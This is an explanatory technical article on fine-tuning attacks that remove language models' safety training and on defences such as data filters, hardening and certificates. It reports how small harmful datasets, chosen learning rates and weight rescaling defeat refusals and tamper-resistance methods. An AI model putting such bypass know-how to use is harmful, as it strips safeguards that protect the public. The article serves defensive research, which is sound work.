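# Heuristic defences for safe fine-tuning of language models and why they give weak guarantees

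## How fine-tuning can undo safety training

A large language model continues a passage of text by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), picking one, appending it and repeating. The probabilities depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers first set the weights by training the model on a very large body of text. The resulting base model will continue almost anything, including a request for help with a crime. Safety training then teaches the model to refuse harmful requests and behave acceptably, mostly through examples of good answers and rewards for answers that human raters or other models prefer.

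The effect can be large. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) compared successive versions of OLMo 3, an open model family whose developers publish the intermediate stages. The base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of a standard set of harmful prompts, and the final Instruct version to 3.9%. Other training also took place between those two versions, so safety training may not account for the whole drop.

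Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of data. A company might use it to teach a model its house style or the vocabulary of its trade. Fine-tuning also alters the behaviour that safety training put in place, and can weaken or remove the model's refusals of harmful requests. This may be accidental or deliberate. Researchers have proposed dozens of defences. Most are heuristic, meaning that plausible reasoning and tests support them, but no proof shows that they work against every attack of a stated kind.

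### Loss, gradient steps and LoRA

Each example in a fine-tuning set consists of a prompt and the answer that the model ought to give. Training needs a number for how far the model is from giving that answer, and this number is the loss. For supervised fine-tuning, the most common method, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write the task as finding the change in weights, Δθ, that minimises

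$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p\left(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta + \Delta\theta\right)$$

Here θ stands for the original weights, m for the number of examples, u for the user's message, s for any standing instructions that precede it, and a for the desired answer. The logarithm turns a low probability into a high loss. A token that the model gives a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6 to the sum, a token at 0.5 adds about 0.7, and a token at 1 adds nothing.

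The gradient gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. In a gradient step, the training program moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and the learning rate sets the size of the move. The program usually computes each step from a batch of examples rather than all of them. An epoch is one full pass through the data, so a thousand examples in batches of fifty make twenty steps per epoch.

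Adjusting every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small added matrices. For example, a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA might train two matrices, one of 4,096 by 8 and one of 8 by 4,096, and add their product to the original. Together the two hold 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many. Microsoft's commercial fine-tuning service uses LoRA, according to its guide, *Customize a model with fine-tuning*.

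The fine-tuning loss has no term for safety. If the training examples pair harmful requests with compliant answers, the loss starts high because a safety-trained model gives those answers a low probability. Gradient steps then raise the probability of complying. The probabilities of all first tokens must add up to one, so as compliant openings become more likely, refusals become less likely. The model uses the same weights for every prompt, so the change can spread to requests that are not in the training data.

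Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) observed this in Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, in *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*. As the model trained on harmful examples, its loss fell on those examples and on harmful examples it had not been trained on. When they raised the share of harmful data in the fine-tuning set, the loss on the original safety examples rose. They interpreted the first trend as the model recovering harmful knowledge from the first stage of training, and the second as the model forgetting its safety training. Many of the defences they survey target one of these two effects.

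It is less clear what survives inside the model. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (November 2026) tested three code-writing models with probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. After the models were fine-tuned on 300 harmful examples, the probes could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, scoring above 0.97 in the later layers on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The paper concludes that the information is still there but no longer leads to refusal. This may not mean that the safety training is intact, because the ability to tell the requests apart seems to come mostly from the first stage of training. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of test on three base models that had never had safety training, and these separated the prompts nearly as well as their safety-trained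 counterparts (0.907 to 0.944, against 0.946 to 0.976).

Some defences try to keep the tuned model close to the original, and for that they need a measure of closeness. One common choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution, P, departs from another, Q:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

In a simple example, a model can open its answer to a harmful request only with a refusal or with compliance. The original model, Q, refuses with probability 0.9 and complies with probability 0.1. After some fine-tuning, the new model, P, does each with probability 0.5. The divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. If further fine-tuning raises the probability of compliance to 0.99, the divergence rises to about 2.22. It is zero if the probabilities have not changed. The order of the models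 matters, since swapping P and Q in the first case gives 0.37. The average divergence also depends on which prompts are included. A tuned model that matches the original on 999 ordinary prompts and has a divergence of 2.22 on one harmful prompt has an average divergence of about 0.002.

### Fine-tuning services and released weights

In a fine-tuning service, users supply data, and the provider runs the training, keeps the weights and gives users access to the tuned model over the internet. The provider can therefore look at the data, choose the training method and test the result before anyone uses it. Microsoft says that a training job in its service fails if the uploaded data contain harmful content above a set level of severity, and that the company tests the tuned model for harmful answers before the customer can deploy it.

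According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company closed its self-serve fine-tuning on 7 May 2026 to organisations that had not used it before, and existing customers will be unable to start new jobs from 6 January 2027. Models already tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models. Microsoft's guide lists OpenAI models and several open models for tuning on Microsoft's platform.

Anyone can download released weights and fine-tune them. The developer doesn't see the training data, runs no checks and cannot recall the copies. An attacker can use any training method, edit the weights directly, and make as many attempts as their hardware allows, keeping the best result. But a user of a fine-tuning service can change little besides the data. When Qi and colleagues attacked OpenAI's service in 2023, the only training setting they could change was the number of epochs.

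These two settings matter most for judging defences, but there are others. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also includes attackers who slip bad examples into somebody else's training data and attackers who publish a corrupted LoRA adapter for others to install.

In both settings, accidents should be treated separately from attacks. In an accident, the user has an ordinary purpose, but the data may contain harmful material that went unnoticed, or may weaken safety even though it is harmless. In an attack, someone fine-tunes the model to make it comply with harmful requests. Huang and colleagues consider accidents more common. They add that a user might corrupt a hosted model for an unusual reason, to get its provider into legal trouble.

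How much a test of a defence can prove depends on whether harmful examples are in the data by accident or were chosen by an attacker. Stray harmful examples in a customer's files do not change when the provider installs a filter, so a filter that catches nine in ten of them in a fair test will probably catch about nine in ten in use. An adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and chooses the attack in response to it, will look for the kind of example that gets through and submit only that, so the test result gives little idea of how well the filter protects against such an attacker.

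### The 2023 demonstrations

In October 2023, two research groups published papers within a day of each other showing that an attack needs little data. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service and Llama-2-7b-Chat using the weights Meta had released. They trained each model on 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests with compliant answers, then tested it on 330 other requests, 30 in each of 11 categories that the companies' usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate was the share of answers rated 5.

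| Harmfulness rate | Before tuning | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8% | 88.8% | 87.0% | 91.8% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 0.3% | 50.0% | 80.3% | 80.0% |

The ten-example attack cost less than $0.20 on GPT-3.5 Turbo and took five gradient steps on Llama. Microsoft's guide sets ten examples as the minimum for a fine-tuning job but warns that so few are not enough to noticeably influence a model's responses. That may be true when teaching a model a new skill, but ten examples were enough to remove refusals. Qi and colleagues also saw smaller rises in harmfulness after training on ordinary, harmless datasets.

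Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Shadow Alignment*, attacked eight models with released weights, from five organisations, by fine-tuning them on 100 examples for about an hour on one graphics processor. They then tested the models on 200 harmful questions from three categories held out of the training data. The models violated the safety rules on 0% to 25.5% of the questions before the attack and on 98% to 99.5% afterwards. Although the training examples were in English, the tuned Llama model also complied with 98.5% of the questions in Chinese and 92.5% in French. Meta had used about 100,000 examples for the model's safety training, compared with the 100 used in the attack.

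The attacked models also kept their general abilities. Llama-2-13B-Chat's average score across six tests of knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and reading fell only from 55.8 to 55.1, and some other models improved slightly.

Both groups fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat model on 100 examples and then measured how often it gave harmful answers. Qi and colleagues reported 80.0%, counting only answers with the worst possible rating, while Yang and colleagues reported 98.5%, counting any answer that broke the rules. The training data and test questions also differed. Because of such differences, rates from different papers are rarely comparable.

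The vulnerability remained in October 2026, when Lee and colleagues reported that fine-tuning on a hundred harmful examples brought refusals close to zero on all six open models they tried, from four model families.

### Measuring harm and capability

The simplest measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model complies with. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, had an attack success rate between 0.72 and 0.79 after fine-tuning with ten harmful examples.

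Measuring the loss of safety training requires a way to decide whether an answer complies with a harmful request. Early work often searched the answers for stock phrases of refusal, which takes little computation but is unreliable. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) instead uses a second language model as the judge, on the grounds that phrase matching misses refusals in fine-tuned models, at a rate that varies with the model's style. An answer that contains no refusal can also be harmless. Lee and colleagues scored 91,090 answers to harmful prompts both for explicit refusal and for unsafe content, and the two scores disagreed on 9,653. In 92% of the disagreements, the answer matched no refusal pattern but the safety classifier rated it safe. When models write out their reasoning, it may contain harmful help even if the final answer is a refusal,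 so Latif and colleagues judge the reasoning and the answer separately.

A harmfulness score gives more detail than a yes-or-no label. StrongREJECT, a widely used scorer, rates each answer from 0 to 1 according to whether it complies and how specific and convincing it is. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a large comparison of attacks and defences, uses StrongREJECT to measure harmfulness and MMLU-Pro, a demanding multiple-choice exam across many subjects, to measure capability. It counts an attack only if the model loses no more than 10% of its original MMLU-Pro score.

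That condition is needed because an attack can raise a model's harmfulness score without clearly raising the risk. Hossain and colleagues used a search program to look for the fine-tuning run that gave the highest harmfulness score, regardless of capability. On Qwen3-8B, it found a run that cut the model's exam accuracy from 59% to 18%. The resulting model answers harmful requests readily and in a convincing tone, but there is little reason to think that its answers are correct. Somebody who wanted instructions for a difficult and dangerous task would be no better off, so an attack that breaks the model in this way does not count as a success.

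The 10% limit is a convention, and Hossain and colleagues say that a successful attack need not always meet it. For example, someone who wants abusive messages doesn't need a model that does well on exams. But the limit seems right for the harms that worry people most, because those require expertise. MMLU-Pro is a rough measure of general capability, but it is adequate here. In Hossain and colleagues' data, when the MMLU-Pro score fell by at least 10%, scores for instruction-following, conversation, mathematics and coding also fell by at least 10% in 79% to 89% of cases.

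Defences must also preserve the model's capabilities. A model that refuses every request would score perfectly on safety but be useless, so careful studies also count refusals of harmless requests. Huang and colleagues require a defence in a fine-tuning service to keep harmfulness low after training on the user's data, and the tuned model must do the user's task about as well as it would have without the defence.

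### Where a defence can act

A defender can intervene at four points, and the setting decides which of them are available.

| Point | What the defender does | In a fine-tuning service | With released weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| The data | Removes harmful examples or adds safety examples | The provider can impose it | Only if the person training the model agrees |
| The training | Penalises or limits change to the model | The provider can impose it | Only if the person training the model agrees |
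| The tuned model | Tests it, repairs it or withholds it | The provider can impose it | Only if the person training the model agrees |
| Before release | Hardens the model so that later harmful fine-tuning works less well | The developer can do it | The developer can do it |

Surveys usually count three stages rather than four. Huang and colleagues group filters, added safety examples and penalties as defences of the fine-tuning stage. Separating defences that act on the data from those that act on the training is useful because a filter has to recognise harmful examples, while a penalty works without anyone inspecting the data. However, a penalty may also limit the learning that the customer is paying for.

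Even a provider with full control does not usually repeat the whole safety training after every customer's job. Huang and colleagues give two reasons: the safety dataset is large, which makes repeating the training for each request expensive, and the extra training may make the model worse at the customer's task. Much of the research on repair is an attempt to get the same effect at lower cost.

When weights are released, whoever does the training controls the first three points. Defences there can still help against accidents. Qi and colleagues suggested that open-source training software could mix in safety examples by default, which a well-meaning user would have no reason to switch off, though an attacker would. Hossain and colleagues conclude that hardening is the only kind of defence that still applies once the weights are public, and it has to withstand whatever training the attacker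 chooses.

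## What a guarantee would have to say

To withstand whatever training an attacker chooses, a model must withstand attacks that nobody has tried yet. A test can't establish this, because it covers only the attacks that the tester ran. A guarantee would establish it by proof. As a formula, it has this shape:

$$\text{for every } a \in A \text{ with } \mathrm{cost}(a) \le B:\qquad \Pr\big[H(\theta_a) \le \varepsilon\big] \ge 1-\delta$$

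Here a is an attack and θₐ are the weights it produces. A is the class of attacks the guarantee covers, for example every fine-tuning run on one model with any data. B is the attack budget, the most data, training steps, computing power or skill the attacker can use. H is a measure of harm, such as the average StrongREJECT score on a set of harmful requests, and ε is the highest value of H the defender will accept. Training and text generation both involve random choices, so the bound may sometimes fail, and δ is the largest acceptable chance of that. For example, a defender might claim that no run of up to 10,000 steps will push the average score above 0.1, except with probability 0.01.

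With a δ of 0.01, an attacker who makes 100 independent runs has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, chance of getting past the bound at least once. Either the budget has to cover all the attempts together, or δ has to be much smaller.

The class A also has to be wide when the weights are public. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists fine-tuning, direct editing of the weights, pruning (deleting some weights), merging with other models and several other interventions. It reports that current safeguards typically fail across this range.

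### Benchmarks and heuristic defences

A benchmark result replaces A with a finite list of attacks. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that even a standard fine-tuning attack can vary in learning rate, number of steps and training algorithm. Ten learning rates, ten run lengths, five algorithms and twenty datasets already make 10,000 combinations, so testers run only a small sample.

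The untested combinations can matter a great deal. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) retrained a Llama model that a hardening method called TAR was supposed to protect. At the lowest learning rate they tried, 510 steps raised its accuracy on a test of hazardous biological knowledge only from 0.29 to 0.31, so a developer who tested only that setting would have reported that TAR worked. At a higher rate, about 66 steps raised accuracy to 0.62.

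Results from different papers can't be combined into one longer list either, because the papers use different attacks, assumptions about the attacker and measures of harm, as Hossain and colleagues found. Many developers publish no results. *Open Technical Problems* names OpenAI's gpt-oss as the only open-weight frontier model its authors know of whose developer reported attacking it by fine-tuning before release.

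A proof is not automatically better than a benchmark, because if A contains a single attack, the proof covers only that attack. A proved bound on a particular model or answer is usually called a certificate. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) calls a certificate for a single attack "attack-relative" and distinguishes it from a robust certificate, which must hold for every attack in a larger family. One attack from that family that succeeds within the budget refutes a robust certificate.

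A heuristic defence has neither kind of certificate. The usual argument for one is that the known attacks work through a particular mechanism and the defence blocks it. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* compares current practice to cat and mouse, in which developers patch a model against a particular attack but leave it open to many similar ones.

An adaptive attacker exploits this, because the defender has to fix the defence before the attacker picks *a*. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) advises researchers to attack their own defences in this way. For example, if a defence works only because attackers follow the gradient, its designers should also test it against Newton's method, which uses the curvature of the loss as well as the gradient.

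### Average-case safety and worst-case security

If a defence is meant only to prevent accidents, the quantity of interest is the average harm over the jobs that ordinary customers submit,

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim P}\big[H(\theta_a)\big],$$

where P describes how often each kind of job occurs. A provider can estimate this average from a sample of real jobs, and has little need of a proof. Against an adaptive attacker, the quantity of interest is the maximum of H over all the attacks in A that fit the budget. A sample of attacks gives only a lower limit for the maximum: things are at least this bad. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues call the first situation the safety regime and the second the security regime.

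The two can differ greatly in the same model. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) added random noise to the weights of Qwen2.5-7B. With a typical change of 0.003 per weight, the model still answered safely at least 90% of the time on a set of harmful requests. They then searched for the most damaging direction in which to change the weights of several models, and the smallest change they plotted destroyed every ability they measured. A model that withstands random noise may therefore still be vulnerable to an attacker, who can choose the direction of the change.

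### A limited but exact claim: the rating of safes

Security claims can be useful without covering every attack. For example, burglary-resistant safes carry ratings such as TL-15, from a standard by the American testing organisation UL. UL (2009) limits the TL-15 test to attacks on the door and front face. According to American Security's *A TL Rated Safe Guide*, two skilled testers attack the safe with tools such as drills (no wider than half an inch), grinding points and pressure devices. They have 15 minutes, counting only the time a tool is in use. The safe fails if they open the door or make a hole of at least six square inches.

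This rating specifies a class of attacks, a budget and a definition of failure, so anyone reading the label can work out what it doesn't cover. Attacks with a torch or through the back of the safe are outside the class, though the standard has a separate rating, TL-15X6, that covers the back. A weekend of undisturbed work is outside the budget.

The rating comes from a test rather than a proof, but the testers are adaptive attackers. Safe and Vault Store, a seller, says that testers in the longer TL-30 test have the manufacturer's blueprints and can take the safe apart beforehand, and it describes the TL-15 test as essentially the same. What these testers can do in fifteen minutes is probably a fair guide to what burglars can do in that time. The comparison with language models is weaker here because each safe has to be opened on the spot, with tools and noise, whereas someone who removes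 a model's safety training can copy the resulting file to everybody else. For models, the effort needed for the first success therefore matters much more than the effort needed for a typical attempt.

### The immunization conditions

*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* applies this way of thinking to hardened models. It assumes an attacker who has a harmful dataset and trains the model on it by ordinary supervised fine-tuning until the attacker's budget runs out. The defender sets a threshold φ, the maximum acceptable harmfulness on some measure f. A model counts as immunized if it meets three conditions, and a fourth is optional.

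The first is resistance, which comes in two strengths. Write M*ₜ for the immunized model after t steps of harmful training. Under strong resistance,

$$f(M^{*}_{t}) \le \varphi \quad \text{for every } t,$$

so no amount of training makes the model harmful. Under weak resistance, the inequality has to hold only up to some number of steps, which the defender tries to make larger than the attacker can afford. In the general formula, weak resistance has a finite B and strong resistance an infinite one.

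The second condition, stability, requires the immunized model to do about as well as the original on harmless tasks. The third, generalization, requires the defence to work against harmful data that the defender never saw. That data could be new examples of the same kind of harm or, more ambitiously, a different kind. For example, a defender might immunize a model using toxic text and then face an attacker who trains it to answer dangerous questions. The optional condition, trainability, is that harmless fine-tuning should still work at roughly its normal speed. A model that nobody can train would be secure, but the paper warns that this would give ordinary users a reason to undo the defence.

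The choice of φ matters as much as the budget. φ can be set to the harmfulness of the safety-trained model before any attack. A weaker option is to require only that the attacked model be less harmful than an undefended model after the same attack, so a defence that cut the attack success rate from 95% to 80% would pass. The paper accepts this weaker option as an early research goal but does not regard it as a real defence.

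Strong resistance may be too strict a requirement. The framework assumes an attacker who cannot afford to train a model from scratch, since one who could would not need the defended weights. But with unlimited steps, fine-tuning becomes training from scratch, so strong resistance makes sense only with some limit on the attacker's total spending. Weak resistance is a more realistic aim. It is measured in training steps, which are a rough unit because, as the TAR result shows, the number an attacker needs depends heavily on the learning rate, which the attacker picks. The conditions also leave out reinforcement learning and direct editing of the weights. They are a specification, and meeting them in experiments would not be a proof.

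### Partition and vote

Proofs of the required kind exist for a related problem, data poisoning, in which an attacker slips bad examples into somebody else's training data. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) proved a bound for image classifiers that holds whatever the bad examples contain.

Their method divides the training set into separate parts, or shards, and trains one model on each. A fixed rule assigns each example to a shard using only the example itself; for images, they used the sum of the pixel values. The models then vote on the label of a new image, and the method outputs the label with the most votes. Adding or removing one training example changes only one shard, and therefore at most one vote.

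Suppose there are 50 models, and 35 vote for "cat" and 15 for "dog". In the worst case, each poisoned example turns a "cat" vote into a "dog" vote, which narrows the lead by two. If ties count against "cat", the number of insertions or deletions that cannot change the answer is

$$\left\lfloor \frac{35 - 15 - 1}{2} \right\rfloor = 9.$$

After nine changes the vote is 26 to 24, and after ten it is 25 to 25 and "cat" loses. Altering an example counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, because the altered version may land in a different shard. The bound therefore covers only four altered examples, or nine if the rule keeps each one in its original shard. Levine and Feizi ensure this for attackers who change only the labels, by assigning images to shards without using the labels.

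The proof assumes nothing about how neural networks learn. Even if the attacker completely controls every model whose shard contains a bad example, the majority vote stays the same. The drawback is that each model sees only a small part of the data. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, at least half of the test images had certificates against more than 500 insertions or deletions, but on the harder photographs of CIFAR-10 the figure was nine. If the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is correct, partition and vote is within a constant factor of the best robustness any scheme could achieve, provided that the models learn from data as efficiently as possible.

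One reason voting can't protect a fine-tuned chatbot in this way is that a language model produces a sequence of tokens. A vote on the fifth token is meaningful only if the first four are unchanged, and an attacker who can flip the first token can change everything after it. Voting on whole answers avoids that problem, but two models that agree in substance will rarely choose exactly the same words, so the votes are split among many different answers.

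The second obstacle is more serious. The theorem compares the ensemble's answer with the one it would have given after training on clean data, and even a unanimous vote of 50 models tolerates only 24 insertions. In a fine-tuning service, the customer may supply every example, which leaves no clean dataset to compare with. All 50 models then learn from harmful examples and vote for the harmful answer, and the theorem certifies only that a few changes to the data would not change that answer. With released weights, the attacker can train a single model instead of an ensemble.

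### Certificates for fine-tuned language models

Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, overcame the first obstacle. In one version of their method, all the models vote on each token before any of them generates the next. They also distinguish two properties that a certificate might cover. Stability means that poisoning cannot change the output at all, and validity means that it cannot produce a particular harmful output. Validity is often more relevant, because most changes of wording do no harm.

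The method was tested on a model that chooses which software tool to call. The 50,000 training examples were split among 500 copies of a one-billion-parameter model, each with its own LoRA adapter. For the median test case, an attacker would have had to tamper with at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the system call a wrong tool. Running the copies one after another on a single graphics processor took 150 seconds per answer, compared with 0.3 seconds for the untuned model.

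The certificates were weaker for safety training. With 20 copies and a budget of nine changes, the basic method could rule out the first token of a specified unsafe answer for only 26% to 55% of prompts, depending on the model. The figures were much higher for an attacker who must corrupt a whole batch of prompts at once. In both cases the certificate covers only a specified string of words, so the same advice in different words would need its own certificate. The certificates also still assume an attacker who tampers with a small part of someone else's data.

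Chen and colleagues take a different approach that places no restriction on the data. Their certificate covers any fine-tuning, harmful or not, that moves the weights by less than a certain distance. It applies to a model with fresh random noise of size σ added to its weights. If p is that noisy model's average safety score before fine-tuning, and the fine-tuning moves the weights a distance d, the average score afterwards is at least

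$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{d}{\sigma}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a number of standard deviations into a probability. The idea is that noise blurs the difference between nearby sets of weights. Before and after fine-tuning, the noisy weights form two overlapping clouds, and the more the clouds overlap, the less any average score can differ between them.

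For Qwen2.5-7B, the values were σ = 0.003 and p = 0.9. The guaranteed score falls to 0.83 at a distance of 0.001, to 0.61 at 0.003 and to 0.02 at 0.01, where the paper puts the edge of the guaranteed region. The shortest fine-tuning run in the paper, on harmful data, moved the weights by 0.071. Training on a standard set of harmless instructions moved them by 0.25 or 3.14, depending on the learning rate. None of these runs was inside the region. To guarantee even a score of 0.5 at a distance of 0.071, the model would have to keep its 90% score under noise about 18 times as large. Larger models tolerate more noise, but Qwen2.5-32B tolerated only about twice as much as Qwen2.5-7B.

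Chen and colleagues reply that real fine-tuning rarely follows the worst direction, so models usually stay safe after much larger weight changes. That is a sensible argument about accidents, but it gives no protection against someone who looks for the worst direction, which was the reason for wanting a certificate. A provider could enforce the distance limit and add the noise, but customers could then teach the model almost nothing, and anyone with the weights could ignore both the limit and the noise.

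Other certificates for language models concern prompts. SmoothLLM runs the model on many randomly altered copies of a prompt and combines the results. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) describes it as the first formal certificate against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around safety training. SmoothLLM's proof assumed that altering enough characters always breaks the attack, and *Towards Realistic Guarantees* replaces this with a weaker, probabilistic assumption. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a certificate for one harmful-request detector against an average of about two changes to the prompt. These proofs assume fixed weights, so they cannot bound what happens when fine-tuning changes the weights.

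None of these certificates bounds the harm done by someone who supplies all the data and trains until the model complies. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that no existing method of resisting harmful training had a theoretical guarantee. They proved that their own method slows training, but only when nobody is trying to get around it.

### Guarantees of the wrong property

A proof can be correct and still concern the wrong property, so a sceptic might doubt that guarantees are worth pursuing. For example, some developers try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, either by filtering it out of the original training data or by erasing it afterwards. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues show that a proof that none of the information remains would not imply that an attacker would need a long time to put it back.

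Their simplest counterexample has one weight, a. The input X is either −1 or +1, the correct answer is X itself, and the model outputs a × X. The developer releases the model with a = 0, so it always outputs zero, which contains no information about the answer. The loss is ½(a − 1)², whose gradient at a = 0 is −1. One gradient step of size 1 sets a to 1, after which the model is always right.

Similarly, in the attention layers of a real language model, multiplying one set of weights by a constant and dividing another set by the same constant leaves every output, and so the information in the outputs, unchanged, but it alters the speed of training. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues tried this on two 6.9-billion-parameter models, one of which had been trained on data filtered to remove a large body of hazardous biology. After 293 steps of retraining, the filtered model reached 58.5% accuracy on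 the training questions and the unfiltered one 68.9%, so filtering seemed to have added some resistance. After rescaling, the filtered model reached 69.3%. The experiment used only three random seeds and a short attack, and the paper does not conclude that filtering is useless. It does show that a certificate has to constrain the process of training as well as the state of the model at release.

The same mistake is possible with other measures. A proof that a tuned model's average KL divergence from the original stays small could be correct even if the model complies with harmful requests, as long as those requests are rare among the prompts. H therefore has to be chosen carefully, but guarantees are still worth pursuing, because heuristic defences also depend on a choice of what to measure, and a formal statement at least makes that choice easy to inspect.

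### Raising the attacker's costs

Another objection is that defences don't need guarantees to be useful, because making attacks harder will put some attackers off. This is clearly true of accidents. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues recommend slowing harmful training in the safety regime, where nobody is trying to speed it back up. The objection is probably also right about casual attackers, who run a published script and give up when it fails.

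It is harder to say how much a heuristic defence raises the cost for anyone else, because that depends on the cheapest attack that works. If a defence makes the standard attack a hundred times as expensive but a small variation costs the same as before, the cost has risen only for people who don't know about the variation. Several hardening methods looked durable in their designers' tests but later failed in this way. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues proved that an attacker who knows enough can undo a broad class of slowing methods by making the model somewhat larger. The starting price is also very low. Even at a thousand times its price, the ten-example attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo would have cost less than $200.

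The guarantee a defence needs depends on the harm. Many people each do a little damage through abuse or petty fraud, so a defence that stops most of them prevents most of the damage. But one determined group may be enough if a model helps it towards a biological weapon, so a defence that stops 99 groups out of 100 could still fail to prevent the harm. For harms of that kind, the defender needs a lower bound on the resources the most capable plausible attacker would need. Weak resistance would provide that bound if somebody could prove it for a realistic class of attacks.

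## Filtering the fine-tuning data

The provider of a fine-tuning service can delete harmful examples from a customer's data before training, without changing the training method. This defence is separate from filtering dangerous knowledge out of the model's original training data.

The argument for filtering has three premises: the harm comes from harmful examples, a filter can recognise each of them in isolation, and too few slip through to matter. If all three held for every dataset, a filter would give fine-tuning services something close to a safety guarantee.

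### Classifiers that read each example

The simplest filter is a classifier, a model that has learnt to tell harmful text from harmless text. It reads one prompt and answer at a time and gives a score for each of several categories, such as violence or fraud. If $c_j(z)$ is the score of example z in category j, and $\tau_j$ is the limit for that category, the filter keeps z only if

$$c_j(z) \le \tau_j \quad \text{for every } j.$$

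OpenAI's Moderation tool and Meta's Llama Guard are two common filters for fine-tuning data. Both were built to screen conversations, so they measure how harmful a text is to a reader, which is not quite the same as how much damage the text does to a model trained on it.

### SAFT: scores from internal representations

A filter can also use the model that the customer wants to tune. As a language model reads a text, each layer turns it into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Choi, Du and Li (2024), in *Safety-Aware Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, used these vectors in a filter called SAFT, which has four steps:

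1. Run every example through the model and record its vector.
2. Subtract the average vector of the whole dataset, which leaves a centred vector $z_i$ for each example.
3. Find the direction $v_1$ along which the centred vectors vary most.
4. Give each example the score $s_i = \langle z_i, v_1\rangle^2$, its squared distance from the average in that direction, and delete it if the score is above a threshold.

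For instance, examples at positions 0.5 and −3 along the direction get scores of 0.25 and 9. The method uses 100 labelled examples only to choose the threshold and the number of directions, which can be more than one.

SAFT assumes that harmful examples lie further from the average than harmless ones. This is plausible when harmful examples are a minority, and Choi and colleagues tested datasets in which they made up 10% to 30%. If most of the data were harmful, the average would lie close to the harmful examples, and the filter might delete the harmless ones instead.

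In one test of the SAFT filter, Llama-2-7B-chat was fine-tuned on 3,000 question-and-answer pairs, a quarter of them harmful. The tuned model gave harmful answers to 39.9% of the test questions without a filter and to 28.8% with SAFT. Deleting the same number of examples at random gave 37.9%, so most of the improvement came from which examples SAFT removed. On a second dataset, SAFT lowered the rate from 18.7% to 14.8%, but random deletion alone lowered it to 16.3%.

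SAFT does not detect harmful examples very accurately. When 30% of the data were harmful, 54% of the examples it flagged were harmful, and it found 59% of the harmful ones. In a set of 3,000 examples, that means it caught 530 harmful ones, missed 370 and deleted 452 harmless ones. Asking the model directly whether each example was harmful worked worse than guessing.

### GradShield: scores from gradients

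SAFT filters examples by where they lie among the others. *GradShield* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates how each example would affect the model. Its ideal score for an example x is the model's safety after fine-tuning on everything except x, minus the model's safety after fine-tuning on everything. A high score means that leaving x out would make the model safer.

Computing this directly would take a separate fine-tuning run for every example, so they approximate it. A gradient step on x changes the weights by $-\eta\nabla L(x)$, where L is the loss and η the learning rate. If S measures safety, the step changes S by about $-\eta\,\nabla L(x)\cdot\nabla S$. The score is therefore

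$$\mathrm{score}(x) = \nabla L(x)\cdot\nabla S,$$

where the dot means multiplying the two gradients weight by weight and adding up the results. (If the training algorithm rescales gradients, GradShield rescales the first one in the same way.) To calculate S, GradShield gives the model a harmful question and compares two possible openings for the answer. S is the model's raw score for "I", as in "I cannot", minus its raw score for "Sure".

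Suppose a model had only two weights. If ∇L(x) is (2, −1) and ∇S is (3, 1), the score is 6 − 1 = 5, and a step with a learning rate of 0.01 lowers S by about 0.05. An example with a loss gradient of (−1, 3) scores zero, and a step on it leaves S roughly unchanged.

The provider first fine-tunes the model on the whole dataset, tests the result for safety, and accepts the job if the model passes. If the model fails, the provider scores the examples, deletes those above a threshold, and trains again from the original model. The threshold is two standard deviations above the mean if the scores form a single bell-shaped cluster, and lies between the clusters if they form two. The provider can adjust the threshold and try again, and it rejects the job if no attempt produces a model that is both safe and useful. Scoring takes about as long as one epoch of training.

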